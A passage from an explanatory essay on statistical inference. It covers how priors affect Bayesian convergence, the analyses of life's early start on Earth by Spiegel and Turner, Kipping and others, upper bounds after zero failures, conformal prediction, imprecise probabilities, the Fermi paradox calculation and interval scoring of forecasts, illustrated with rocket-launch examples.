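Two of the priors for launch (a) show how it can fail. Anna gives half her probability to "never fails", and Ben has a uniform prior, which gives it zero probability. If the rocket keeps succeeding, their forecasts for the next flight both approach certainty, but they never get closer on whether the rocket will ever fail. After a hundred successes, Anna is 99% sure that it never will, and Ben is still sure that one day it will. If the rocket fails, Anna drops "never fails", and her forecasts are identical to Ben's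 from then on. Ben is therefore certain that they will come to agree, while Anna initially gives this only an even chance.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what the first forecaster believes will happen. Neither this theorem nor Doob's gives a number of flights by which two people must agree.

### Models with infinitely many unknowns

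A success rate is a single unknown number, but some models, such as those for the shape of a whole curve, have infinitely many unknowns. In such models, a prior that looks harmless can prevent learning from the data.

The blog post *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* gives a medical example, simplified here. Suppose patients come in a million types, and a doctor gives each type's survival rate its own independent uniform prior. Before seeing any data, she is nearly certain that the average survival rate across types is very close to 0.5, because a million independent rates average out. She then observes 100 patients, each of a different type, and 80 survive. Her estimate rises to 2/3 for each survivor's type and falls to 1/3 for the type of each patient who died. The other 999,900 types stay at 1/2, so her estimate of the average rises only to 0.50001, whereas an estimate that ignored the types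 would be about 0.8.

The post's first remedy is to draw an overall rate from a uniform prior and then let the types vary around it, which is the hierarchical model behind partial pooling. This works for the overall average, but the author doubts that anyone could build a prior that gives sensible answers to every question a researcher might later ask.

More data would eventually correct the doctor, but data don't always correct a prior. The statistician David Freedman made this problem famous in the 1960s. According to Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, Freedman proved that the posterior converges only for a "meagre" (topologically small) set of combinations of truth and prior. For the rest, the posterior keeps shifting its weight without settling. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found an example in an ordinary-looking problem, estimating the centre of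 a symmetrical distribution of unknown shape. For some true shapes, the posterior swings for ever between two wrong answers.

Kleijn thinks these results show only that a condition was missing, and that Lorraine Schwartz had already supplied one in 1965. Her theorem requires that tests can eventually separate the truth from distant alternatives, and that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, where a neighbourhood contains alternatives that are hard to distinguish from the truth using data. An analyst with such a model should check a condition of this kind before relying on a large sample to correct the prior.

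### Belot's objection

In *Objectivity and Bias*, the philosopher Gordon Belot objects to the certainty these theorems produce. He considers someone who sees an endless series of zeros and ones, one at a time, and must judge whether the whole series has some property. He argues that in some such problems failure is typical, yet a Bayesian can't be humble about the chance of success.

An engineer wants to know whether a rocket's failures will ever stop for good. She is open-minded, so a long enough run of successes would always persuade her that they have stopped, and enough new failures would always persuade her that they haven't. If the rocket succeeds until she is 90% sure the failures are over, then fails until she is 90% sure they aren't, and keeps alternating this way forever, she will never settle on an answer. Yet mathematically, she must be certain before the first flight that no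 such history will occur.

The usual reply is that "typical" has a topological meaning here and implies nothing about probability. In the same topological sense, the share of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Nobody treats this as an objection to the law of large numbers, because such sequences have probability zero.

The reply is fair, but Belot is right that the engineer's certainty comes from her prior and not from her observations. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, point out that Bayesian inference never guaranteed a good posterior for every possible data set. Misleading data are improbable, but only given the prior. An engineer who doubts her prior should therefore also doubt her certainty that she will converge.

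### The origin of life: one case and three priors

Researchers who ask how easily life arises on planets like Earth have a sample of one. Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) dates the oldest undisputed microfossils to 3.465 billion years ago and disputed chemical traces of life to 4.1 billion years ago. Many people have inferred from this early start that life arises easily.

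Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested that inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They assumed that life arises on a habitable planet at a constant rate, λ (lambda), per billion years, so the probability that it arises within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt).

They also corrected for a selection effect. Humans appeared nearly four billion years after life did. If evolution always needs a few billion years to produce observers, nobody could live on a planet of Earth's age where life began late. So the relevant question is how probable an early start is among planets where life began in time:

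P(early start | λ) = (1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

Here t₁ is the time within which life did arise on Earth, and t₂ is the time within which it had to arise for anyone to be here now. In the paper's optimistic case, these are 0.2 and 3.0 billion years. If λ is very high, an early start is certain. If λ is very low, life probably arose only once and was equally likely to do so at any time in the 3.0 billion years, so the probability of an early start is 0.2/3.0, or 1/15. The data therefore favour a very high rate over a very low one by 15 to 1. With the conservative dates, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

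The formula gives 1/15 for every very low rate, so we can't use the early start to distinguish a rare event from a nearly impossible one, and their relative probability depends only on the prior. The table shows the probability that λ is below one origin per billion years under three priors that all allow rates from about 0.001 to 1,000.

| Prior | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
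| Uniform in λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Uniform in log λ | 50% | 12% |
| Uniform in 1/λ, the average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The 12% is Spiegel and Turner's figure, although direct integration of their formula gives 9%. The other rows use the same formula. The first and third priors determine the conclusion before any geological evidence is considered.

A prior can have this effect without the analyst noticing. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start on Earth that life is probably common on Earth-like planets. Spiegel and Turner found that Lineweaver and Davis's method amounted to using a uniform prior on the probability that life arises within a billion years. For low rates, this prior is nearly the same as the one in the table's first row.

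Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior because it gives every order of magnitude equal weight. But it needs a lower limit, and nobody knows what that limit should be. If it is 10⁻¹¹ per billion years, roughly one origin in our galaxy, their formula gives a 16% probability that λ is below 0.001. If it is 10⁻²², roughly one origin in the observable universe, the probability is 32%.

### Kipping's odds

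The astronomer David Kipping tried to find a result that doesn't depend on the prior. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), he treats the time that intelligence needs to evolve as a second unknown, where Spiegel and Turner had tried a few fixed values. He then compares two extremes, one in which life usually arises fast and one in which it usually takes far longer than it did on Earth.

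Let T be the period during which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and t the delay between the first oceans and the first trace of life. Suppose that intelligence usually evolves slowly. For an early enough trace of life, the calculation goes like this:

1. If life arises fast, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in the window. The true start of life could be anywhere in the period t before its first trace, so the time intelligence took is known only to within t. The probability of a match with Earth's history is t/T.
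2. If life also arises slowly, every pair of waiting times that fits into the window is equally likely. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. The pairs that match Earth's history fill a square with an area of t², so the probability is 2t²/T².
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of T/(2t) in favour of a fast origin.

If observers had not been necessary, an early start would have given odds of T/t, so correcting for selection halves the odds. The odds are higher if intelligence usually evolves faster than the calculation assumes, so T/(2t) is a minimum.

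Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, added a new date for LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. The odds depend on which evidence one accepts:

| Earliest evidence of life | Billion years ago | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Greenland stromatolites | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
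| Carbon traces in zircon crystals | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence". With the LUCA date, the odds stay at 10 to 1 or more however long Earth remains habitable, even if an unknown civilisation existed 535 million years ago. Kipping cautions that the LUCA date may be wrong and that conditions like early Earth's may be rare.

The first caveat is serious because the 95% interval for LUCA's age, 4.09 to 4.33 billion years, corresponds to odds from about 8 to 36. The date comes from molecular clocks, which estimate ages from differences between genes. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, which produced the date, explains that errors build up towards the root of the family tree, where LUCA is. Such dates also depend on their own priors. For example, *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*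 uses a uniform prior between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago for the first split after LUCA.

### Whether Earth counts as a random draw

Life's early start on Earth is one piece of evidence about how easily life arises, and the mere fact that life exists here is another. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the mere fact can't favour either hypothesis, because people were bound to find themselves on a planet with life whether life arises easily or not.

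Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disagrees, arguing that by Carter's reasoning three heads in a row could never count against a fair coin, since the heads have already happened. Whitmire says the analyst should instead start from the time before life arose, when Earth was an ordinary member of the class of lifeless Earth-like planets. Whitmire also argues that because the time life needs depends on chemistry and the time a planet stays habitable depends on its star, life probably needs either much less time than is available or much more. In the first case life was nearly certain to arise on Earth, and in the second the probability was below 1/10. With equal priors on the two cases, the fact that life did arise makes the probability of the first above 0.91.

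The coin comparison leaves out how the case came to be observed. Someone would have seen the three tosses whatever the result, but nobody would have been around to observe a lifeless Earth. Whitmire treats Earth as a random draw from all Earth-like planets, while Carter treats it as a draw from those that produced observers. Carter's choice is better because it matches how people came to know about Earth.

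Brewer and colleagues reach a similar view more formally. They imagine a reasoner, Alice, whose evidence is her own existence with all her memories. More inhabited planets mean more chances for someone exactly like Alice to exist, but the probability that an observer picked at random would be Alice falls as the number of observers grows. The two effects cancel. Her existence is therefore evidence only against rates of life so low that the universe would probably contain no observers. Brewer and colleagues reject using the first effect alone. With a logarithmic prior, it would lead Alice to conclude, with 99.9% probability, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, without having looked at any other planet.

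They then add the timing of life's start. If life starts half a billion years into a ten-billion-year window, their formula favours the best-fitting rate over very low rates by only about 7 to 1. They conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. They also show that Kipping's formula is compatible with an earlier one of Brewer's, and that the two differ only in which facts count as data and which as background.

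### Conclusions that survive a change of prior

In all these analyses, an early start favours a fast origin over a very slow one, whatever the prior. The size of the effect depends on dates and modelling choices, and the main estimates range from 1.1:1 to about 15:1.

Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 do not establish that life probably arises fast. They raise a prior probability of 50% to 93%, but they raise 1% only to 12%, and one in a million to about one in 77,000. The odds are independent of the prior only because they are calculated before it is applied.

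Kipping prefers the Jeffreys prior for the share of reruns of Earth's history in which life would arise. This prior gives equal probability to shares above and below one half, but only 0.06% to shares below one in a million. A chemist who suspects that the first cell required an extraordinary accident would not accept this prior as neutral.

Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, found that an even earlier date for life can add almost no information about the rate at which life arises once that date is very early compared with the shortest waiting time the prior allows. They thought a survey of other planets for signs of life was the most direct way to measure the rate.

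A second, independent origin of life would change the answer far more, because people could have found themselves in a solar system without one. If researchers found that life had arisen separately on Mars within half a billion years, the probability that λ is below 0.001 would fall from 32% to less than one in 100,000 under the logarithmic prior with the lowest limit. Under the prior that is uniform in 1/λ, the probability that λ is below one would fall from 99.4% to about 45%. Both calculations assume that Mars and Earth have the same rate and that neither planet seeded the other.

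## Setting the width of the error bar

Reasonable priors put the chance that flight eleven fails between 4.5% and 10%. That range shows how much the prediction depends on the prior. An error bar for the rocket's failure rate has to show how far the true rate may be from the estimate, and under the uniform prior there is a 31% probability that the true rate is above 10%.

As with the coaching programmes, an error bar for an average can be much narrower than one for the next case. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that the engineer measured the fuel left after each of the ten flights and found an average of 5.0 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the 95% error bar for the long-run average runs from 4.3 to 5.7 tonnes, but someone deciding how much fuel to load for flight eleven needs the error bar for that flight, which runs from 2.6 to 7.4 tonnes.

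An average is easier to estimate than a single flight's outcome only because many flights share that average. But a forecaster may never see the same combination of features twice. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that in that situation, without further assumptions, estimating the median outcome for cases exactly like the new one is as hard as predicting the new case itself.

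A launch can only succeed or fail, so an interval for its outcome contains either one result or both, which is seldom useful. A predictive probability for the flight and an error bar for the underlying failure rate are more useful.

### Upper bounds after no failures

If the failure rate is p, the probability of n straight successes is (1−p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

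upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flights without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3 divided by the number of flights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A rocket that fails 26% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on all of its first ten flights. The FAA's bound of 0.15 comes from the same calculation with 20% in place of 5%.

The last column is the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. It works because (1−p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) is 0.05 when np is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, thirty operations without a death are still compatible with a death rate of nearly one in ten.

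The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. The engineer needs a prior to say that the rate itself has a 95% probability of being below some figure. After ten successes, that figure is 24% with a uniform prior and 17% with a Jeffreys prior.

Analysts often choose an upper bound or a flat prior to be cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this can mislead when someone uses the result in a further calculation. Suppose the rocket has five critical parts, none of which failed in the ten flights. An analyst who gives each part a 26% chance of failing and treats the parts as independent will conclude that the next flight has a 78% chance of failure. Yet the same ten flights give an upper bound of 26% for the whole rocket.

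Cautious bounds can also lead an operator to choose the wrong rocket. A rocket with 90 successes in 100 flights has a 95% upper bound of about 16% on its failure rate, so an operator who compares bounds will prefer it to the rocket with ten successes in ten flights. But Laplace's rule gives the older rocket an 11% chance of failing on its next flight and the newer one 8%. Winkler and colleagues argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and so advise using all the available information in the prior.

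### Conformal prediction

For a numerical outcome, conformal prediction gives an error bar without requiring a prior or a bell curve. It assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version that splits the data in two. Suppose another builder's rocket has flown 40 times, and its engineers want a 95% error bar for the fuel it will use on the next flight.

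1. They use 21 of the flights to fit a formula that predicts fuel use from, say, the weight of the payload.
2. They apply the formula to the other 19 flights and record the size of each error.
3. The next flight will also have an error, which makes 20 in all. If the flights are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the probability that it is the largest is at most 1/20.
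4. They take the largest of the 19 known errors, say 0.8 tonnes. The error bar is the formula's prediction plus or minus 0.8 tonnes, and it has at least a 95% chance of containing the true figure.

The guarantee holds even if the formula is poor, although the error bar will then be wide. With m errors in step 2, the rule is to take the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is 0.95 × (m+1), rounded up. For 99 errors that is the 95th. For 18 errors it is the 19th, which does not exist, so the method needs at least 19 cases in step 2 to give a finite 95% error bar. An engineer with ten flights, and a formula she chose without using them, can get a finite error bar with a guarantee of at most 10/11, or 91%.

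The guarantee is an average over all the samples the engineer might have collected, and it may not hold for the one she has. Suppose again that exactly one of eleven engines will fail. A forecaster predicts that the eleventh will succeed if the first ten do, and otherwise allows for either outcome. The forecaster is wrong only when the bad engine comes last, which happens one time in eleven. But whenever the first ten succeed, this prediction is certain to be wrong. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions work on guarantees that take account of the particular sample collected. As the engine example shows, such guarantees require assumptions beyond exchangeability.

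The guarantee also holds only on average over new cases. In Barber and colleagues' example, a doctor predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and 95% of the predictions are right. Every prediction for patients under 25 could still be wrong, as long as more than 95% are right for older patients. A young patient would reasonably want an error bar that is 95% reliable for people their age.

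No useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual without further assumptions. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, studied methods that guarantee this coverage for every exact combination of features, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that the error bars must have infinite average width for almost every combination, except possibly those shared by a nonzero fraction of the population. This is because the forecaster has probably never seen anyone exactly like the new patient. Unless outcomes are known to change smoothly with features such as age and blood pressure, this patient's outcome could be completely different from everyone else's.

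Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee something weaker, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One way is to use 99.5% error bars for everyone. Then even if all the misses occur in one such group, they affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. But a 99.5% error bar needs at least 199 cases in step 2 and is usually much wider than a 95% one. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this approach. A forecaster can get narrower error bars by requiring coverage only in certain groups, such as patients with similar features, but must then decide which similarities matter, as the engineer did when she chose a reference class.

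### Walley's range of priors

In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a method for someone who has no prior information. His example is a closed bag of coloured marbles. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and we want the probability that the next marble is red. Laplace's approach adds one imaginary draw of each colour to the real draws. This gives 2/8 if we list the colours as "red" and "not red", 2/9 if we list red, blue and green, and 2/16 if we list ten colours. Walley thought the answer should not depend on the list.

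He kept the idea of imaginary observations but did not say what colour they are. If there are k of them, then at one extreme none is red and at the other all are. For s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds therefore lies between

s/(n+k) and (s+k)/(n+k)

With k = 2, the probability of another red marble is between 1/8 and 3/8, however we list the colours. For launch (a), the probability of success is between 10/12 (83%) and 12/12 (100%). This is a range of predictive probabilities, and the true success rate could lie outside it.

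The width of the range is k/(n+k). It starts at 100 percentage points and falls to 17 after ten flights and 2 after a hundred. It depends only on how many cases the forecaster has seen. Philosophers call a range like this, or the set of priors behind it, an imprecise probability.

In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) explains why k is usually 1 or 2. As k approaches zero, the method becomes the overconfident Beta(0, 0) prior. If k is very large, the range hardly narrows, whatever the results. With k at 1, the range for launch (a) is 91% to 100%, which includes the answer from Jeffreys's prior. The two extreme priors for k = 1 also reproduce standard frequentist bounds, and one gives exactly the 26% upper bound on the failure rate after ten successes. With k at 2, the range also includes Laplace's answer.

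A well-informed person's answer can still fall outside the range. A prior based on the record of other first launches, Beta(15, 7), gives launch (a) a 78% chance of success. This is outside the range because that prior counts as much as 22 flights, while Walley's counts as much as two.

The range also doesn't account for doubt about the reference class. For launch (b), with k = 2, the eight first launches with new engines give 40% to 60%, all twenty first launches give 64% to 73%, and the builder's own ten flights give 83% to 100%. These ranges don't overlap. Unless the engineer has evidence about which class is relevant, or how much weight to give each, her error bar should run from 40% to 100%.

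### What should narrow an error bar

An engineer who doesn't like such a wide error bar may look for a better model. But on average, only information reduces uncertainty. For a single prior, this follows from a simple identity:

average variance after the data = variance before − variance of the updated estimate

Under a uniform prior, the variance of the success rate is 0.083. One flight will move the estimate from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, with equal probability, and the variance of that movement is 0.028. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.055, so an observation that can't move the estimate can't narrow the error bar.

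A model that assumes more may give a narrower error bar from the same data. For the twenty first launches, the model in which all new versions share one success rate gave a standard deviation of 0.10 for the redesigned rocket, and the model in which rates vary between versions gave 0.20. Switching from the second model to the first would halve the engineer's error bar without another launch. The narrower bar is justified only if new versions share a rate, and she can't establish that from the twenty launches.

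Records of rocket versions that flew many times are evidence about the redesigned rocket, even if none of those versions resembles it, because they could help test the assumption that connects it to the other rockets.

A proof or a calculation can also justify a narrower error bar. It adds no observations, but it can show people something their evidence implies that they hadn't seen. At the rodeo, for example, adding up the original counts proved that Alfred had paid. An engineer can calculate from measured strengths and loads that a joint will hold, and she should then be as sure of that as she is of the measurements and the theory.

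If she runs a thousand simulated launches and 950 succeed, she knows fairly precisely what success rate her model implies. But the runs provide no information about whether the model is right, so she should not count them as real flights in a Beta distribution.

Real evidence can also make an error bar wider. If flight eleven fails, the posterior changes from Beta(11, 1) to Beta(11, 2). The variance rises from 0.0059 to 0.0093, and the failure rate that the engineer is 95% sure not to exceed rises from 24% to 34%. She has more data but is less certain, because the failure contradicts what the first ten flights suggested. The identity above still holds because it concerns the average variance. Before the flight, she gave an 11/12 probability to a success, which would have narrowed the error bar, so the average variance she expected after the flight was 0.0054, lower than the original 0.0059.

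### The argument that probabilities should be sharp

The most direct objection to imprecise probabilities is that a rational person would never have them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, starts from a case that seems to favour the other side. A stranger takes three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. It seems natural to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%, when asked for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga then offers two bets, one immediately after the other:

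- Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it is not.
- Bet B wins $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it is not.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of toothpaste is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so a person with a single probability will always want at least one. But if a person's probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at one end of the range and not at the other. Most proposed rules for such cases treat each bet as optional, so they allow the person to refuse both.

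Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. But if the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, it is odd for it to justify an exact price for a bet. Refusing Bet A could instead narrow the range to 60% to 80%, so that the person accepts Bet B, but then the person would have changed their opinion about the bag without any new evidence about it. A rule could also forbid refusing both bets in a row. Then two people with the same beliefs, who care only about money and face the same Bet B, would have different obligations merely because one of them had refused an earlier bet.

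Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that Elga's argument fails against one decision rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain, over the whole range of probabilities, is highest. Someone who follows this rule can foresee that if she accepts Bet A she will also accept Bet B and gain a certain $5, and that if she refuses Bet A she will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing, so she accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point but noted that the rule has its own drawback, since it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also disputes Elga's conclusion.

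The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) endorses another reply, that a problem about decisions does not show that ranges misdescribe beliefs. This seems enough for the engineer's purposes. When she has to bet, she can choose one number and use it for both bets, while still reporting that her evidence is compatible with a range of others.

### Sets of priors that never learn

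A wide set of priors can prevent learning altogether. If the engineer accepts every Beta prior, whatever its weight, then after ten successes Beta(1, 99) gives a 10% chance of another success, and other priors in the set give every figure between 0% and 100%. The range is just as wide after a thousand successes, because the set always contains priors that outweigh the data.

Excluding extreme opinions does not solve the problem. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the forecasts will still cover everything between, say, 10% and 90% after any finite record, even if every prior must begin with a forecast in that range and give some probability to every interval of possible rates. Beta(12, 88), for instance, begins at 12% and reaches only 20% after ten successes. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio between a and b would make learning possible, but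 a limit of nine to one would still allow Beta(12, 88) and priors with the same ratio and much larger a and b. The set needs a limit on the total weight, a + b, which Walley's method provides by fixing k.

Such a limit is awkward for philosophers who use sets of priors to avoid going beyond the evidence. James Joyce, one of the best known of them, holds that a person's set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. He accepts that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias would then learn nothing from any number of tosses, and he argues that such a person also has no settled view about what the tosses would show.

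Vallinder replies that the problem would extend beyond such coins. Nearly every prior is compatible with having no evidence, so a person who followed Joyce's rule from the beginning could learn about almost nothing. To avoid this, the person has to exclude some priors without evidence against them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma, since the ways out seem to conflict with the principle that beliefs should reflect only evidence.

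Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends a large class of imprecise probabilities that can learn. They use priors that each have a starting probability and a weight, as in Carnap's rule. If the priors differ in starting probability but have the same weight, their forecasts begin far apart and come together because they respond to data at about the same rate.

Bradley's reply shows that ranges and learning are compatible, but Vallinder is right that the weight, k, is a further assumption. It also has a large effect. For launch (a), the lower end of Walley's range falls from 83% when k is 2 to 67% when k is 5 and 31% when k is 22. An engineer who uses a range instead of a single prior still has to choose how quickly to learn, and she should defend that choice with what she knows about rockets.

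### Information that makes the range wider

Learning something can also widen a range no matter what the evidence turns out to be, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White drew attention to this in 2010 with an example about a coin, which can be adapted to a rocket. Suppose the engineer knows that a valve has a 50% chance of being stuck, but has no idea whether its warning light is wired correctly, so that it comes on when the valve is stuck, or backwards, so that it comes on when the valve is fine.

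Let q be the probability that the wiring is correct, which for her could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the valve is stuck is q if the light is on and 1 − q if it is off. Either way, her probability that the valve is stuck changes from exactly 50% to a range from 0% to 100%.

White considers this absurd. The light seems to provide no usable information, and if the engineer knows she will have the range from 0% to 100% whatever she sees, it seems she should have it already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the light is irrelevant only if q is exactly one half. For every other value it is evidence, but she doesn't know in which direction. The two ranges also differ, because an engineer who thought the wiring was probably right would become more confident that the valve was stuck if the light was on and less confident if it was off. For each value of q, the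 two possible answers average 50%, as they should.

This reply explains dilation but does not stop it from harming decisions. Suppose the engineer can pay $4 for a bet that returns $10 if the valve is stuck. Before she looks at the light, her expected gain is $1. After she looks, the lowest expected gain in her range is a loss of $4, so she would refuse the bet under the rule that Elga's argument did not refute. Because she foresees this, she would pay up to $1 not to look. With a single probability, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that only part of Good's result holds for ranges.

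In practice, the engineer should check the wiring. If she can't, she has good reason to leave the light out of her calculation and report that she did. Dilation is therefore mainly a warning against adding evidence whose meaning is unknown, such as test results from an uncalibrated instrument.

### Decisions with a wide error bar

Critics also object that a very wide range can't guide a decision. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected value of a bet on either heads or tails could be anything from the worst result to the best. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that this leaves the decision-maker unable to choose. Defenders reply that a method shouldn't produce a preference when the evidence doesn't favour either option.

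How much this matters depends on where the range lies relative to the highest risk the operator will accept. After ten straight successes, with k at 2, the chance that the next flight fails is between 0% and 17%. If the operator will launch a cheap satellite at any risk below 20%, the whole range is low enough to launch. If the operator will carry a crew only at a risk of 2% or less, the range is too wide to settle the decision. Its upper end is 2/(n+2) after n straight successes, so it would take 98 of them to bring it down to 2%.

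When the range includes the threshold and the operator can't wait, someone has to choose a number or a rule for dealing with the worst case. The engineer can help by giving both a best estimate and the range. For launch (b), she might report 70%, with a range of 40% to 100%. An insurer can then base the premium on the 70% and add a charge for the risk that the true figure is nearer 40%. If she reported only the 70%, the insurer would have no reason to add the charge.

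### A calculation about empty galaxies

Leaving out an error bar can also reverse a conclusion. The galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen many times, yet nobody has found any sign of it elsewhere. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. People often approach it by multiplying a series of factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, using a single best estimate for each.

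*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses invented numbers to show what can go wrong. Suppose the probability that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally plausible.

1. The best estimate for each factor is the midpoint, 0.1. Multiplying nine of these gives one in a billion.
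2. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect life at 100 of them. The probability that all the stars are empty is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be astonishing.
3. Now let each factor vary independently over its whole range, and work out the probability of an empty galaxy for each combination. Averaged over all the combinations, it is 21%.

The average number of stars with life is 100 in both calculations, but the one that uses only the midpoints doesn't show how much the number can vary. When the factors vary, a few combinations produce thousands of such stars and pull the average up, while half produce fewer than about nine. If several factors are small, their product is tiny and the galaxy is probably empty.

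The answer also depends on how wide the ranges are. Narrowing each factor's range to between 0.05 and 0.15 would leave the midpoints unchanged but reduce the probability of an empty galaxy from 21% to roughly one in ten thousand. The ranges could therefore create the puzzle if they were unjustifiably narrow, or make it disappear if they were unjustifiably wide.

For the real factors, Sandberg and colleagues used ranges based on their reading of the science and found a 52% probability that the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is below one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which life begins. They gave this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so a value 10⁵⁰ times lower than their middle estimate would not be surprising. The probability was still 41% with the most optimistic published estimates for every other factor. Raising the middle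 estimate for the rate by ten orders of magnitude made little difference because the distribution is so much wider than that. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the rate really is that uncertain. They argue that it is, because the time needed to form a suitable molecule by chance grows exponentially with the molecule's size, and nobody knows how large the first one had to be or whether some chemical process made it easier to form.

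## Checking stated error bars against outcomes

To test a set of 90% error bars, wait for the outcomes and count how many fall inside. If about nine in ten do, the bars are calibrated. But a forecaster can easily pass this test with intervals that are all useless. The philosopher Kevin Dorst imagines someone who must give ten intervals. Nine of them run from zero to infinity, and the tenth puts the population of the United Kingdom between one and two million. Nine of the ten contain the true value, so the set counts as calibrated.

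The interval score prevents this by charging for width. For a 90% error bar it is

score = width of the bar + 20 × distance from the bar to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside the bar, and lower scores are better. For other levels, the 20 becomes 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the bar. A miss of a given size therefore adds more to the score when the forecaster claimed more certainty, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains.

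Take the rocket that had an average of 5.0 tonnes of fuel left after its first ten flights. The engineer's 90% error bar for a later flight, calculated in the same way as her 95% bar, runs from 3.1 to 6.9 tonnes. Her colleague Clara is surer of herself and says 4.2 to 5.8. Omar wants to be safe and says 2.0 to 8.0. Suppose the next ten flights end with 3.4, 4.1, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3, 5.6, 5.9 and 7.1 tonnes left. (These figures are fictitious.)

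| Forecaster | Hits | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 6 of 10 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Omar | 10 of 10 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| The engineer | 9 of 10 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

Clara missed four times, by 2.3 tonnes in total, which gives her a penalty of 46 points over the ten flights. Omar never missed, but his intervals were 6 tonnes wide every time, and the penalty for that width left his score barely better than hers.

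With a factor of 20, forecasters score best by stating the bar they actually believe. Raising the top of the bar by 0.1 tonnes adds 0.1 to the score on every flight, but takes off 20 × 0.1, or 2, on flights that end well above the bar. The change therefore improves the average score only if more than one flight in twenty ends above the bar. The same holds at the bottom, so the best bar leaves out 5% of flights at each end.

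The score has two practical drawbacks. Conformal prediction gives an infinitely wide bar when there are too few cases, and such a bar has an infinite score. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) therefore leaves these bars out of the average and reports separately how common they are. The score also depends on the size of the numbers, so one question about national populations would outweigh a hundred about fuel. A theorem in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) allows forecasters to score logarithms instead, which compares misses by ratio rather than by absolute difference.

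### How many outcomes a test needs

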